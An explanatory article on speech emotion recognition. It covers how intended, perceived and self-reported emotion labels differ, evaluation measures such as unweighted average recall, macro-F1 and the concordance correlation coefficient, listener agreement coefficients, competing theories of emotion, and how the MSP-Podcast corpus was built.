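# Recognising emotion, prosody, age and accent from speech: what counts as a reliable label

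## What can be recognised from a voice, and what does a label record?

People who hear a stranger on the telephone soon form a view of the stranger's mood, age and home region, and they notice which words the stranger stresses. Researchers use the term paralinguistic information for what a voice conveys beyond the words. Software that recognises it has uses in call centres, tutoring, health screening and voice assistants. One large branch of this work is speech emotion recognition, in which software assigns an emotion to a recording. Developers train and test such software on a corpus, a collection of recordings with labels. The label is the answer counted as correct, so a test score is only as reliable as the labels.

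Suppose a corpus contains a four-second telephone clip in which a woman says "I told you it was Thursday." Is she angry, which word does she stress, how old is she, and where is her accent from? A transcript doesn't settle any of these questions, but the words already suggest irritation, so a system could answer the first one correctly without using the sound. The correct answers would also have to come from different sources, because there is a record of her age but not of her anger.

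The first emotion corpora, from the late 1990s, avoided that difficulty by using acted speech, which people perform on instruction for a recording. *The INTERSPEECH 2009 Emotion Challenge* (Schuller, Steidl and Batliner, 2009) reports that they typically held about 500 turns by about ten speakers in a studio. The challenge it describes, held at the main annual conference on speech research, was the field's first open competition. It used natural speech, which people produce for their own purposes, from 51 German children talking to Sony's robot dog Aibo. A hidden operator steered the dog and sometimes made it disobey. *The INTERSPEECH 2010 Paralinguistic Challenge* (Schuller, Steidl and colleagues, 2010) added age, gender and a speaker's level of interest. The software of that period worked from a few hundred or more hand-designed measurements of pitch, loudness and voice quality. Large neural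 networks, which derive their own measurements from raw sound, have since replaced most of that software. The corpora have also grown. The 2025 Interspeech emotion challenge supplied 84,260 training clips, according to *Lessons Learnt* (2025). The newest systems are audio language models, which take sound as input and answer questions about it in text. *VoxEmo* (Zhang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them on 35 emotion corpora in 15 languages.

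### Passing states, patterns and lasting traits

Schuller, Steidl and colleagues (2013), in *Paralinguistics in speech and language*, sort what can be recognised from a voice by how long it lasts. Emotion, stress and interest are short-term states; age, dialect and personality are long-term traits; and sleepiness, drunkenness, illness and depression fall in between. Feng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Vox-Profile*, a set of standard tests for English speech, similarly separate "static" from "dynamic" traits. Researchers agree less on the terms than on the distinction. In *Which Evaluation for Which Model?*, de Seyssel and Dhekane (2025) use "paralinguistic" only for passing expression and class accent as "indexical" information, meaning who the speaker is and what group the speaker belongs to.

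Stress is harder to place on that line. It belongs to prosody, the melody, rhythm and loudness of an utterance, which can serve many functions. Stress on "told" makes the caller's sentence a reproach, while stress on "Thursday" corrects a date. A high rising tone at the end of a sentence very often marks a question. Because of this variety, de Seyssel and Dhekane place some prosody tests under linguistic structure, some under expression and some under reasoning. Creaky voice, an irregular low rattle of the vocal folds, is even harder to place. Schuller and colleagues list it as a sign of bored resignation in one British accent and of commiseration and complaint in Tzeltal, a Mayan language. Other people creak all the time, as a trait. A listener who has only four seconds of one voice can't tell whether the creak is a trait or an expression of how the speaker feels.

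Labellers can record a trait once per speaker and use that label for all of the speaker's clips, but they need to label a state separately in each clip. In the Aibo corpus, the labellers labelled each word because a child's mood could change within a single turn.

### Where labels come from

In acted corpora, the label is usually the emotion the actor was told to express. If the director asks for anger, the clip is labelled "anger", whether or not the actor conveyed it. This is the intended label. It takes little effort to produce, and it gives the corpus equal numbers of clips for each emotion by design. Of the 28 acted corpora that Zhang and colleagues catalogued, 24 have only intended labels.

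In natural speech, no director tells the speaker which emotion to express, so all seven natural corpora in the same catalogue rely on perceived labels, which are what listeners report hearing. For the Aibo recordings, five advanced linguistics students listened independently, and a word received a label when at least three of them agreed. Of the 48,401 words, 4,707 had no such majority. For the 2010 task on interest, the organisers averaged the ratings of four psychology students instead of counting votes. Those students watched video, so the labels rest partly on faces and posture, while the competing systems received only the sound.

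Speakers can also label their own feeling, age or accent, and for feeling this is the only direct testimony. But people misreport, sometimes in a consistent direction, and averaging over many people does not remove that kind of error. For example, *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) cites a study of dating websites in which men and women both overstated their height, men more often and by more.

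A speaker's age can be checked against a date of birth, and Schuller and colleagues treat it as a trait whose correct answer can be fully objective. But corpus builders seldom inspect documents. For the 2010 challenge, a recruiting company found 954 speakers in set age groups, and the organisers compared each speaker's group with the birth date the speaker stated. Six young people had given a wrong age. Their labels rest on the company's assurance that they were indeed young.

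A label can also come from a speech synthesiser, when a developer sets it to produce an angry voice and labels the output as anger. Like an instruction to an actor, this label records what somebody asked for, so people need to listen to the clip and check the label before it can stand for what listeners hear. In *EmoNet-Voice* (2025), for example, experts receive a clip with a single emotion already attached and judge whether that emotion is absent, weakly present or strongly present.

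### Reliability and validity

Any of these procedures can be judged on reliability and validity. Reliability is how consistently a procedure gives the same result. Validity is whether the label measures what it is said to measure. Jacobs and Wallach quote a question for each: "can it be repeated?" and "is it right?" They compare reliability to low variance in statistics and validity to freedom from bias, and they stress that validity is a matter of degree.

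Agreement among listeners is evidence that a label is reliable, but not that it matches the speaker's emotion. When people speak clearly to help a hard-of-hearing or foreign listener, they slow down, raise and vary their pitch, and put more energy into the high frequencies. Some of these features also occur in angry speech. In *Perceived Anger in Clear and Conversational Speech*, Morgan, Ferguson and colleagues (2022) used 14 bland sentences, such as "Use the word bead in a sentence", each spoken by eight people in a clear and in a conversational style. Listeners chose among anger, fear, disgust, sadness, happiness and neutral. The speakers had no emotional intention in either style, yet listeners heard anger more often in the clear versions. Younger adults, younger adults with a simulated hearing loss, and older adults with and without hearing loss all showed this pattern, though the older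 groups heard less anger overall.

The experiment measured how often people heard anger, but did not report how closely they agreed on each sentence. Suppose that five listeners all pick "anger" for one of the clear recordings, and five more do the same the following week. The label would then be perfectly reliable. It would also be a valid record of how the voice comes across, but it would be wrong as a record of the speaker's anger, and adding listeners would not correct it. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022), which concerns a different field of measurement, notes that poor reliability may call only for a better instrument, without changing the underlying idea of what to measure. For emotion labels, poor reliability might call for clearer instructions or a larger panel, whereas poor validity calls for a different question. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) treats the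 actor's instruction, the listeners' verdict and the speaker's report of feeling as observations of different things. Which of them should be called "the emotion" is disputed.

### Categories and scales

Emotion labels usually come from a list of categories. The podcast corpus behind the recent Interspeech challenges uses eight: anger, happiness, sadness, fear, surprise, contempt, disgust and neutral. The corpora in *VoxEmo* have between three and fourteen categories, and a clip labelled "disgust" in one corpus may have no matching category in another. A hard label assigns a single category to each recording, so it cannot show that a caller is half amused and half annoyed.

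The alternative is to place each clip on continuous scales, usually three. In the 2025 challenge described in *MEDUSA* (2025), each scale runs from 1 to 7. A high score for arousal means that the speaker sounds active rather than calm, a high score for valence that the emotion is positive, and a high score for dominance that the speaker sounds strong. The irritated caller might score 5 for arousal, 2 for valence and 5 for dominance. A frightened caller could score about the same for arousal and valence but 2 for dominance, which is the main reason for keeping the third scale. Scales capture degree, and the designer does not have to choose a list of emotions. But they lose some distinctions that ordinary words make easily, and one person may give a 5 where another would give a 4.

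### How a system produces an answer

The possible answers of a trained classifier are fixed when it is built. The systems that Feng and colleagues tested are built in the usual way. An encoder, a network already trained on large amounts of speech, turns the clip into lists of numbers, one for each brief slice of time at each of its layers. The classifier takes a weighted average across the layers, passes the result through a small additional network, and averages over time, so that a clip of any length becomes a single list. A last layer converts this list into one score per category, and the highest score is the answer. For arousal or valence, the last layer gives a number between 0 and 1 instead. During training, the developer compares these outputs with the labels and adjusts the network to reduce the difference, so if the labels record the instructions given to actors, the classifier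 learns to predict those instructions.

An audio language model also begins with an encoder, but the encoder feeds a language model that writes text, so the tester has to turn emotion recognition into a written request. Zhang and colleagues told the model that it was a speech emotion recognition system, listed the permitted labels, asked for exactly one, and used a program to search the reply for it. They counted a reply as an error if the program could not match it to a label, so a refusal to guess would score the same as a wrong guess.

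A model's score depends partly on how the request is worded. Zhang and colleagues tested five versions, some of which asked the model to transcribe the clip or describe the voice before answering. For Qwen2-Audio, one of their two models, the best and worst versions differed by more than 20 points out of 100 on 11 corpora, and the gap reached 49 on one. Both models were small, at about seven billion parameters, and larger ones may vary less. Still, two published scores for the same model on the same corpus may not be comparable if the requests differed.

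### Four measures of success

Accuracy is the simplest score: the share of recordings on which the system's answer matches the label. Let *N* be the number of recordings and *C* the number of categories. For a category *c*, let *N<sub>c</sub>* be the number of recordings with that label and *n<sub>c</sub>* the number of those that the system gets right. Then

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c} n_c$$

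The trouble is that natural speech is mostly neutral. In the Aibo corpus the listeners' majority was "neutral" for 39,169 of the 48,401 words, or 81%. Unweighted average recall corrects for this. Recall is the share of a category's recordings that the system identifies, and the measure averages it over the categories with equal weight, however rare some of them are:

$$\text{UAR} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c} \frac{n_c}{N_c}$$

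Take a corpus of 1,000 clips, 80% of them neutral, and compare a modest classifier with a program that answers "neutral" every time.

| Label | Clips | Right, always "neutral" | Right, modest classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 800 | 800 | 560 |
| Happy | 80 | 0 | 48 |
| Sad | 70 | 0 | 42 |
| Angry | 50 | 0 | 30 |
| Accuracy | | 80% | 68% |
| Unweighted average recall | | 25% | 62.5% |

The program that ignores the sound is 12 points more accurate. Its unweighted average recall is (100 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 25%, which is what blind guessing among four categories would give. Schuller and colleagues made unweighted average recall the main measure in 2009 for this reason. On their five-category test, always choosing the most common category gave 65.1% accuracy and 20% recall. One of their baseline systems had 65.6% accuracy and 28.9% recall. After they standardised the data and balanced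 the training examples, its accuracy fell to 39.2% and its recall rose to 38.2%. Papers often label accuracy "WA", for weighted accuracy, and unweighted average recall "UA", for unweighted accuracy, which is easy to misread.

Recall has a gap of its own. If a system finds 40 of the 50 angry clips but also calls 160 neutral clips angry, its recall for anger is a healthy 80%, although four out of five of its alarms are false. Precision catches this. It is the share of a system's answers of category *c* that are right, here 40 / 200 = 20%. The F1 score combines precision *P<sub>c</sub>* and recall *R<sub>c</sub>* as their harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low, and macro-F1 averages it over the categories:

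$$F1_c = \frac{2P_cR_c}{P_c+R_c}, \qquad \text{macro-F1} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_c F1_c$$

In this example, the F1 for anger is 0.32. The always-neutral program gets 0.89 for neutral and zero for the rest, a macro-F1 of 0.22. The 2024 challenge on podcast speech ranked its entrants by macro-F1, according to *MSP-Podcast SER Challenge 2024* (2024). Macro-F1 and accuracy can change by quite different amounts. *Lessons Learnt* lists a 2025 baseline with an accuracy of 0.475 and a macro-F1 of 0.330, and a newer system with 0.605 and 0.355. Accuracy rose by 13 points and macro-F1 by less than three, so the newer system probably improved mostly on the common categories.

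Scales need a different measure, since a prediction of 4.9 for a label of 5 is nearly right. Ordinary correlation is too forgiving: predictions that are always two points too high correlate perfectly with the labels. The concordance correlation coefficient, the competition measure for emotion in *AVEC 2016* (2016) and later contests, penalises such errors. Rearranged slightly from the version in *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026), the formula is

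$$\text{CCC} = \frac{2\,\text{cov}(x,y)}{(m_x-m_y)^2+s_x^2+s_y^2}$$

where *x* stands for the predictions and *y* for the labels, *m* and *s* are their means and standard deviations, and cov is the covariance, which equals the ordinary correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. A value of 1 means that every prediction equals its label. If the labels are 2, 4 and 6 and the system answers 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is a perfect 1, but the coefficient drops to 0.8 because the system has squeezed the range. A system that gives every clip the same middling value scores 0.

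On podcast speech, the best single models that Feng and colleagues tested reached about 0.59 for arousal and 0.67 for valence. The higher score for valence is surprising, because arousal is audible in loudness and pitch. Schuller and colleagues had called valence a poor candidate for purely acoustic modelling, since speakers so often signal approval and disapproval through their choice of words. Modern encoders, many of them trained for transcription, probably pick up the words along with the tone. A related system that also received the text did better than the audio-only one on both scales, especially valence.

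## Is the right answer what the speaker felt, meant or conveyed?

A tired employee answers a customer's call. Her manager has told her to sound cheerful, so she says "How lovely to hear from you" as brightly as she can, and the caller takes it as sarcasm. A labeller could defensibly mark this recording "tired" (the felt emotion), "cheerful" (the intended emotion) or "sarcastic" (the perceived emotion).

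The lens model is one way to explain how what a speaker felt, meant and conveyed can differ. *The expression and perception of emotions* (Busso and Narayanan, 2008) adopts it from the psychologist Klaus Scherer. In this model, the speaker encodes a state in voice, face and posture, the signal may lose something on its way to the listener, and the listener infers a state from what arrives. Any of these steps can go wrong. A call-centre employee may not manage a bright voice, the telephone line may dull it, and the caller may expect sarcasm from call centres. If a speaker means to show what she feels and every step succeeds, the three labels coincide and a corpus can use any of them. Several experiments have measured how often they differ.

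### Actors who rated themselves

One such experiment used *IEMOCAP* (Busso, Bulut and colleagues, 2008), an acted corpus from the University of Southern California that emotion researchers still use widely. Seven professional actors and three drama students, in five male-female pairs, recorded about twelve hours of dialogue. They performed some of it from memorised plays and improvised the rest from set situations. In one situation, an airline has lost a passenger's bag and offers $50 for something that cost over $150; the passenger is furious and the clerk tries to stay calm.

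Each situation had a target emotion, but the team did not use the targets as labels because the actors might not have produced them. Six students rated the 10,039 turns, with three judging each turn. They watched the turns on video and in order, so they could use the actors' faces, the words and the earlier dialogue. As in the 2010 task on interest, the raters had more evidence than a system that receives only the sound.

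For 74.6% of the turns, one emotion received more votes from the raters than any other. Fleiss' kappa over the whole corpus was 0.27, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The raters often split between similar categories. On turns with a majority for anger, 17% of the votes went to frustration, and on turns with a majority for happiness, 18% went to excitement.

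Six of the actors later rated their own improvised turns with the same tool. On average, their choices matched the listeners' majority label on 60% of turns, while the listeners' own choices matched it on 79%. One actress matched on only 44% of her turns, and another on 79%, slightly more than the listeners did on her turns. The comparison favours the listeners because their own votes determined the majority. With three raters and a majority of two, they could hardly have scored below 67%.

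Busso and Narayanan tried to remove that advantage. They left out one rater at a time and calculated how much agreement changed when they added that rater's labels back. Adding an actor lowered kappa in all six cases, on average from 0.343 to 0.321. Adding a listener raised it in four of six cases, on average from 0.270 to 0.279. The shifts are small, but a second measure, of how widely votes spread over the categories, also showed a significant difference between actors and listeners.

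Part of the mismatch seems to come from vocabulary. The actors chose "other" for 9.6% of their turns, against 1.4% for the listeners. They wrote in words such as "irritation", "curious" and "shocked". When both groups used scales for valence, arousal and dominance instead, the difference between them disappeared. The average distance between one rater's scores and the mean of the other two was 1.30 for actors and 1.34 for listeners. An actor and a listener may well agree that a turn is negative and agitated but disagree about whether to call it anger.

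None of this measures felt emotion very well. An actress playing a furious passenger may be enjoying herself. Busso and Narayanan treat the actors' ratings as an approximation of what the actors meant to convey, and concede that people may be unaware of their own emotional state. The actors also knew how the team had designed the scenarios.

### Players who reported what they felt

*Arousal and Valence prediction in spontaneous emotional speech* (Truong, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2009) describes an attempt to measure what speakers felt, using recordings of people who were not acting. Twenty-eight people played the shooting game Unreal Tournament, each teamed with a friend. The organisers offered bonuses, made monsters appear suddenly and interfered with the players' mice and keyboards. Afterwards the players watched recordings of their own face, voice and game, and rated their arousal and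 valence every ten seconds. Six observers then rated 2,400 short stretches of speech, with three observers rating each stretch. They saw and heard the player but did not see the game.

The players' ratings correlated with the observers' average at 0.33 for arousal and 0.41 for valence, which means the two sets of ratings shared 11% and 17% of their variation (the square of each correlation). Truong and colleagues then trained the same kind of software on each set of ratings and tested it on players whose speech was not in the training data. The table shows how well the software's predictions correlated with the ratings.

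| Label to predict | Arousal | Valence |
|---|---|---|
| Player's own report | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Average of three observers | 0.55 | 0.41 |

For the players' own valence, the average error was 0.36 on a scale from −1 to 1, the same as for a program that always answers "neutral".

*Speech-based recognition of self-reported and observed emotion in a dimensional space* (Truong, van Leeuwen and de Jong, 2012) added the players' words to the acoustic measurements and again found self-reported emotion much harder to recognise than observed emotion. It also found that averaging several observers' ratings improved the software's performance, which complicates the comparison because averaging cancels out individual quirks. Each player's report was one person's rating, given without a chance to pause the video, and the researchers had to match it to speech that began within about three seconds of the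 prompt. So some of the gap in the table probably comes from noise in the self-reports, and the rest from feeling that did not reach the voice.

A comparison with single observers would be fairer. *Assessing agreement of observer- and self-annotations in spontaneous multimodal emotion data* (Truong, Neerincx and van Leeuwen, 2008) had come close to one, using a small part of the same recordings. Agreement among observers ranged from 0.32 to 0.52 depending on what they could see and hear, and agreement between player and observers was only "somewhat lower". Felt and perceived emotion seem to differ in this corpus, but by less than the software's scores suggest.

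The actors in IEMOCAP agreed much more closely with the other raters on the same kind of scale, with a correlation of 0.80 for valence. One likely reason is that an actor is trying to convey an emotion, while a player who has just lost in a game isn't. IEMOCAP's raters also followed whole dialogues, whereas the Dutch observers judged stretches of about two seconds without seeing what the player was reacting to.

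### Listeners who guessed the instruction

The acted corpus CREMA-D (Cao, Cooper and colleagues, 2014) allows a comparison of intention with perception on a larger scale. In its 7,442 clips, 91 actors speak 12 fixed sentences as if angry, disgusted, afraid, happy, sad or neutral. Cao and colleagues recruited 2,443 people online, and each judged 90 clips: 30 with sound only, 30 with video only and 30 with both.

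People named the intended emotion 40.9% of the time from sound alone, 58.2% from video alone and 63.6% from both together. Guessing among six answers would give about 17%, so the voice clearly carries information about the instruction, but listeners without the picture still named a different emotion more often than not. People needed both face and voice to recognise disgust and fear, while one of the two was often enough for anger and happiness. In *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition*, two thirds of listeners' individual judgements of an acted Italian corpus matched the instruction, so the figure depends on the actors and the procedure.

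Suppose that a program hears CREMA-D's clips without the video and names the emotion the director asked for 70% of the time. It would beat the human listeners by a wide margin, but it would have trained on thousands of labelled clips of the same 12 sentences, and the listeners had no such practice. Its score would not show that it understands callers better than people do. Researchers sometimes use CREMA-D and IEMOCAP in one experiment, taking CREMA-D's labels from the director's instructions and IEMOCAP's from listeners' judgements. One score then measures how often the program matches the instructions, and the other how often it agrees with listeners.

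### What theories of emotion expect of a voice

How much these gaps matter depends partly on what an emotion is, and psychologists disagree about that. On the basic emotion view, a few emotions, such as anger and fear, each have a typical expression from which a trained observer or a machine can identify the emotion. Voices vary around this pattern because people suppress what they feel, follow social rules about what to show, or express it in a local style. A basic emotion theorist would say that the employee's bright voice masks the expression of what they actually feel, which might still be partly audible. On this view, intended and perceived labels are imperfect measures of a definite state, and better actors or more listeners should make them more accurate.

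Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues reviewed the evidence for this view in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019) and found it much weaker than most people assume. They agree that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict. But people feeling the same emotion do not consistently make the same facial movements, and the same movement goes with different emotions or with none, as when somebody scowls in concentration. They add that researchers have not documented the effects of culture and context well enough to generalise.

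"More often than chance" is a low bar. A vocal cue can meet it and still usually occur without the emotion, just as high recall can go with low precision. Suppose one caller in 20 is angry, 60% of angry callers raise their voices, and 10% of the others raise theirs because the line is bad. A raised voice is then six times as common among angry callers, but only 24% of the callers who raise their voices are angry.

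Barrett and colleagues' distinction between recall and precision also applies to voices, but their findings on how often an expression accompanies an emotion don't, because they reviewed faces. In Morgan and colleagues' recordings of clear speech, listeners heard anger although the speakers only meant to be intelligible, just as a scowl of concentration can be mistaken for anger.

Defenders of basic emotions have softened their position. Barrett and colleagues quote Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro, who wrote in 2017 that neither facial movements nor vocal cues have a "one-to-one correspondence" with experiences of emotion. Researchers still disagree about how much the expression of an emotion varies and why. Basic emotion theorists attribute most of the variation to outside influences on expression, such as politeness. Their critics regard it as part of the emotion, because a person who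 is angry at an obstacle may shout, laugh or go quiet, depending on what is likely to overcome it. If the critics are right, "anger" covers a varied family of episodes, and labelling what a speaker feels requires knowledge of the person and the situation as well as the voice.

The main reply to the critics comes from research across cultures, because listeners should struggle to recognise emotion in foreign voices if vocal expression is only local habit. A meta-analysis summarised in *Second Language Ability and Emotional Prosody Perception* (2016) found that people recognise anger and sadness in foreign voices quite reliably, but happiness much less so. *Processing emotional prosody in a foreign language* (2022) reports that German and Israeli listeners both rated angry, fearful, happy and sad speech highest on the emotion the speaker was meant to convey. In 2019, Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner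 and colleagues played 2,519 speech samples by 100 actors from five cultures to listeners in the United States and India, and found at least 12 kinds of emotion that both groups recognised. These kinds blended into one another rather than forming separate categories, which departs from the original theory.

This is good evidence that people share a code for communicating emotion by voice, but weaker evidence that the code reveals what speakers feel, since the speakers in such experiments are usually actors. In *Cross-cultural decoding of positive and negative non-linguistic emotion vocalizations* (2013), Laukka, Elfenbein and colleagues instructed actors from four countries to produce sounds that would convey given emotions, and Swedish listeners then chose from a fixed list. This tests whether listeners recognise the emotion an actor intended to convey, but not whether the actor felt it.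 The sounds also contained no words, so the results may not hold for speech. In *Superior Communication of Positive Emotions Through Nonverbal Vocalisations Compared to Speech Prosody* (2021), listeners recognised awe, interest and tenderness better than chance from wordless vocalisations but not from the tone of spoken sentences.

Appraisal theories take a position in between. They hold that an emotion arises from how a person judges a situation, such as whether it is new, pleasant, urgent or under control. A voice may carry traces of these judgements even if it has no single pattern for anger. Nordström, Laukka and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion appraisal dimensions inferred from vocal expressions are consistent across cultures*, had actors in Australia and India act out situations that provoke eight emotions, among them pride, relief and shame. Listeners in both countries described the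 situation behind each voice instead of naming the emotion, and their descriptions were generally consistent. Raters for a corpus built on this theory would judge whether the speaker seems to be facing something urgent, or something beyond her power. In the tired employee's case, they might find this easier than choosing an emotion.

Larsen, Das and colleagues (2026) argue in *Modelling Emotions is an Elusive Pursuit in Affective Computing* that emotion software should use scales such as arousal and valence because categories hide too much. In IEMOCAP, turns labelled "happy" range widely in arousal and dominance. They also ran three ready-made emotion models on its text, sound and faces, and all three gave the same answer on only 4.18% of the turns. This disagreement is hard to interpret, since inaccurate models also disagree. The wide ranges are better evidence, although some of the spread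 must come from the raters, who agreed only moderately about arousal. The actors' self-ratings support Larsen and colleagues up to a point, because actors and listeners were closer on the scales than on the emotion names. The game players' ratings do not support them, because players and observers were far apart even though they used scales. Cowen and Keltner's work is also evidence against their view, because categories explained listeners' judgements across cultures better than valence did.

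### The case for and against acted speech

Much of this evidence comes from actors, and researchers have argued for decades about whether to use them. Acting gives the designer control. For example, the Geneva corpus used in *Sensory Modality Shapes the Representational Structure of Emotion Recognition* (2026) has ten actors expressing 14 emotions in meaningless pseudo-utterances, so neither a listener nor a machine can guess the emotion from the words. Actors can also express emotions that people rarely show near a microphone. The mix of emotions in natural corpora depends on the source. Busso, Lotfian and colleagues (2025) note in *The MSP-Podcast Corpus* that television programmes about troubled relationships lean towards negative emotions and casual conversation towards positive ones. Acting also gives researchers a documented label, because they know what the actor was told to express,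 whereas they have no such record of what a speaker felt.

The usual objection to acted corpora is that actors exaggerate, and that fixed sentences leave out most of the ways in which people vary. Hiring better actors may not help. *On the Role of Acting Skills* (Krahmer and Swerts, 2008) compared real expressions of emotion with simulated ones. Participants judged experienced actors' expressions to be more extreme and less real than amateurs', the opposite of what Krahmer and Swerts had expected. Systems trained on acted corpora also tend to do worse in real applications, where people often blend several emotions.

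The instructions given to actors may be partly at fault. In Northeastern University's *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements–and neither can AI*, Lisa Feldman Barrett objects that a bare request to look sad about a cousin's death invites a stereotype. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* (Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, 2021) found varied facial expressions in photographs of professionals portraying emotional states. The IEMOCAP team had reasoned similarly about speech, and gave its actors a partner, a situation and a director who discouraged caricature. It is still uncertain whether the resulting speech resembles real anger, but it is more likely to do so than 12 sentences acted in six emotions.

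The podcast corpus behind the recent Interspeech challenges contains 409 hours of natural speech from more than 3,641 speakers, and at least five listeners labelled each turn. Because emotional moments are rare in podcasts, the team used existing recognition software to choose likely emotional passages for the listeners to judge. This yields more of the rarer emotions, but it probably favours expressions that software can already detect. Podcast speakers also know that they have an audience, so although their speech counts as natural, some of their enthusiasm may be put on for the job, like the tired employee's.

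### Which claims each label can support

Labels of intended emotion support a claim about acting, for example that a system can tell which of six emotions a director asked for. That is useful for searching an archive of voice acting. The same labels support a claim about what people hear only if listeners confirm them, and in CREMA-D listeners mostly did not when they heard only the audio.

A perceived label supports a claim about how a voice comes across to people who are like the raters and have the same evidence. This is the right target for a manager who wants to know whether callers will hear sarcasm in an employee's voice, and a caller's opinion on that can't be wrong in the way that a guess about the employee's mood can. However, IEMOCAP's labels describe how actors seemed to students who watched them through a whole conversation, and the actors may seem different to a stranger on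 the telephone.

Claims about what a speaker felt need at least self-reports, which still record only what people say they feel. The correlations of 0.25 and 0.18 from 2009 came from software that used 117 hand-designed measurements, and current systems may do better. Busso and Narayanan found that actors and listeners disagreed, but still recommended listeners' labels as the best available substitute when self-reports are missing, and warned that those labels might be inaccurate. A developer with only listeners' labels can fairly sell software that estimates how an employee sounds to callers, but would have to ask staff how they feel before selling it as a way to find exhausted employees.

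## How far do listeners agree about emotion?

An estimate of how an employee sounds to callers is useful only if different callers hear roughly the same thing. The obvious check is to play the same clips to several listeners and count how often their labels match. But some labels will match by chance, especially when there are few categories. Two people picking at random will match on half the clips with two categories and on one in eight with eight. *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* credits Scott and Cohen with the usual remedy of correcting the observed agreement for the agreement expected by chance. The result is called an agreement coefficient, and emotion researchers mostly use three of them.

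### Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Cohen's kappa applies when the same two listeners put every clip into one of several categories. If *P<sub>o</sub>* is the share of clips on which they agree, and *P<sub>e</sub>* the share on which they would agree by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

To estimate *P<sub>e</sub>*, researchers multiply the share of clips that one listener put in a category by the share that the other put in it, then add up the products for all the categories.

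Suppose two listeners label 100 clips as neutral or angry and agree on 70. If the clips are ordinary telephone calls, each listener might call 75 of them neutral and 25 angry. Chance agreement is then 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.20. If the clips come from a complaints line, each listener might use each label 50 times. Chance agreement then drops to 0.50 and kappa doubles to 0.40, although the listeners still agree on 70 clips.

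| | Ordinary calls | Complaints line |
|---|---|---|
| Both say neutral | 60 | 35 |
| Both say angry | 10 | 35 |
| They disagree | 30 | 30 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 62.5% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.20 | 0.40 |

*Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* reports that kappa-like measures generally come out higher when raters use all the categories about equally often. In simulations in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, the effect became evident once one category exceeded 60% of cases. Natural speech easily exceeds that share. In the Aibo corpus, 81% of words were neutral.

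Statisticians disagree about whether this is a fault. One can argue that listeners who say "neutral" most of the time have shown little ability to tell emotions apart, so the lower score is fair. Kilem Gwet objects that kappa misestimates how much agreement is due to chance, and his coefficient, AC1, estimates it differently. For the two sets of clips above, AC1 would be 0.52 and 0.40, which reverses their order. Coefficients from different corpora can therefore be compared directly only if the mix of emotions, the list of answers and the formula are all similar.

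Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among more than two listeners, and different people may label different clips as long as each clip gets the same number of labels. The observed agreement is the share of listener pairs who chose the same label for a clip, which is a strict standard. If three of five listeners choose anger and the other two choose sadness and disgust, anger is the clear winner, but only three of the ten possible pairs match. This is why IEMOCAP can have a kappa of only 0.27 although about three quarters of its turns have a winning emotion.

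Krippendorff's alpha allows missing ratings and any number of listeners, and it works for scales as well as categories. It compares *D<sub>o</sub>*, the average disagreement between ratings of the same clip, with *D<sub>e</sub>*, the average disagreement between ratings picked at random from the whole corpus:

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For ratings on a scale, disagreement is usually measured as the squared difference, so a 5 against a 4 counts as 1 and a 5 against a 2 counts as 9. The mix of clips matters here too. If ratings of the same clip have a variance of 1, and the clips also differ from each other with a variance of 1, alpha is about 0.5. If the same listeners rate a less varied set of clips, with a variance of only 0.25 between clips, alpha falls to about 0.2, even though they listen just as carefully.

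### Making the MSP-Podcast corpus

Busso and colleagues spent ten years on MSP-Podcast, the corpus behind the recent Interspeech challenges, and described its final release in 2025. They collected 6,007 podcasts with licences that allow redistribution, and found about four fifths of them by manually searching for topics likely to stir emotion. Software then cut most of the podcasts into speaking turns of 2.75 to 11 seconds, because shorter turns give listeners too little information to judge the emotion, and the emotion may change during longer ones. Other programs removed turns with several speakers, fewer than five words, or too much music or noise.

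This left millions of turns. To find those likely to be emotional, the team used recognition models, some working from the sound and others from the transcript, and ranked the turns by each model's prediction. They used more than 48 criteria so that the corpus would not reflect the quirks of a single model. They picked turns from the top of the lists, which were separate for men and women, and a trained person listened to each one before it went to the raters.

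At least five raters heard each turn without the rest of the podcast. They scored its valence, arousal and dominance from 1 to 7 and chose one primary emotion from the eight categories, or typed their own word under "other". They also ticked every secondary emotion they heard, from a list of 16 that includes frustration, amusement and concern. The turn's label is the primary emotion with the most votes, and its score on each scale is the raters' average.

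The first raters were online workers. The team mixed in turns that already had labels and stopped a session when a worker's answers differed too much from those labels. Around September 2021, the team noticed that workers were taking new tasks the moment they appeared, and that some batches came back with every turn labelled "happy". They suspected bots, so they suspended the workers concerned and hired students, usually 14 to 20 at a time, who first had to pass a screening test. Each student received a weekly report on their agreement with the others. Students who fell below a threshold had to relabel some turns on which they had differed from a consistent group of colleagues, and were then shown the colleagues' answers. The team also deleted 44,968 ratings by 430 online workers with poor agreement, and students relabelled those turns. The finished corpus has about 1.45 million ratings,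 two thirds of them from 75 students.

These checks must have removed many meaningless ratings. But they also select raters for agreement and train them to agree, so listeners who had not been selected or trained would probably agree less about the same podcasts than the published coefficients indicate.

### Agreement on podcasts

The table shows agreement for the whole corpus and for two of its test sets. For the unselected set, the team labelled every usable turn in 117 podcasts rather than searching for emotional ones. The balanced set has 400 turns for each of the eight emotions. The figures for primary emotion are kappas, and the rest are Krippendorff's alphas. Busso and colleagues call the kappas Cohen's in one place and Fleiss' in another, but only Fleiss' suits this many raters.

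| | Whole corpus | Unselected set | Balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary emotion | 0.411 | 0.294 | 0.510 |
| Valence | 0.508 | 0.228 | 0.593 |
| Arousal | 0.441 | 0.205 | 0.610 |
| Dominance | 0.386 | 0.212 | 0.584 |

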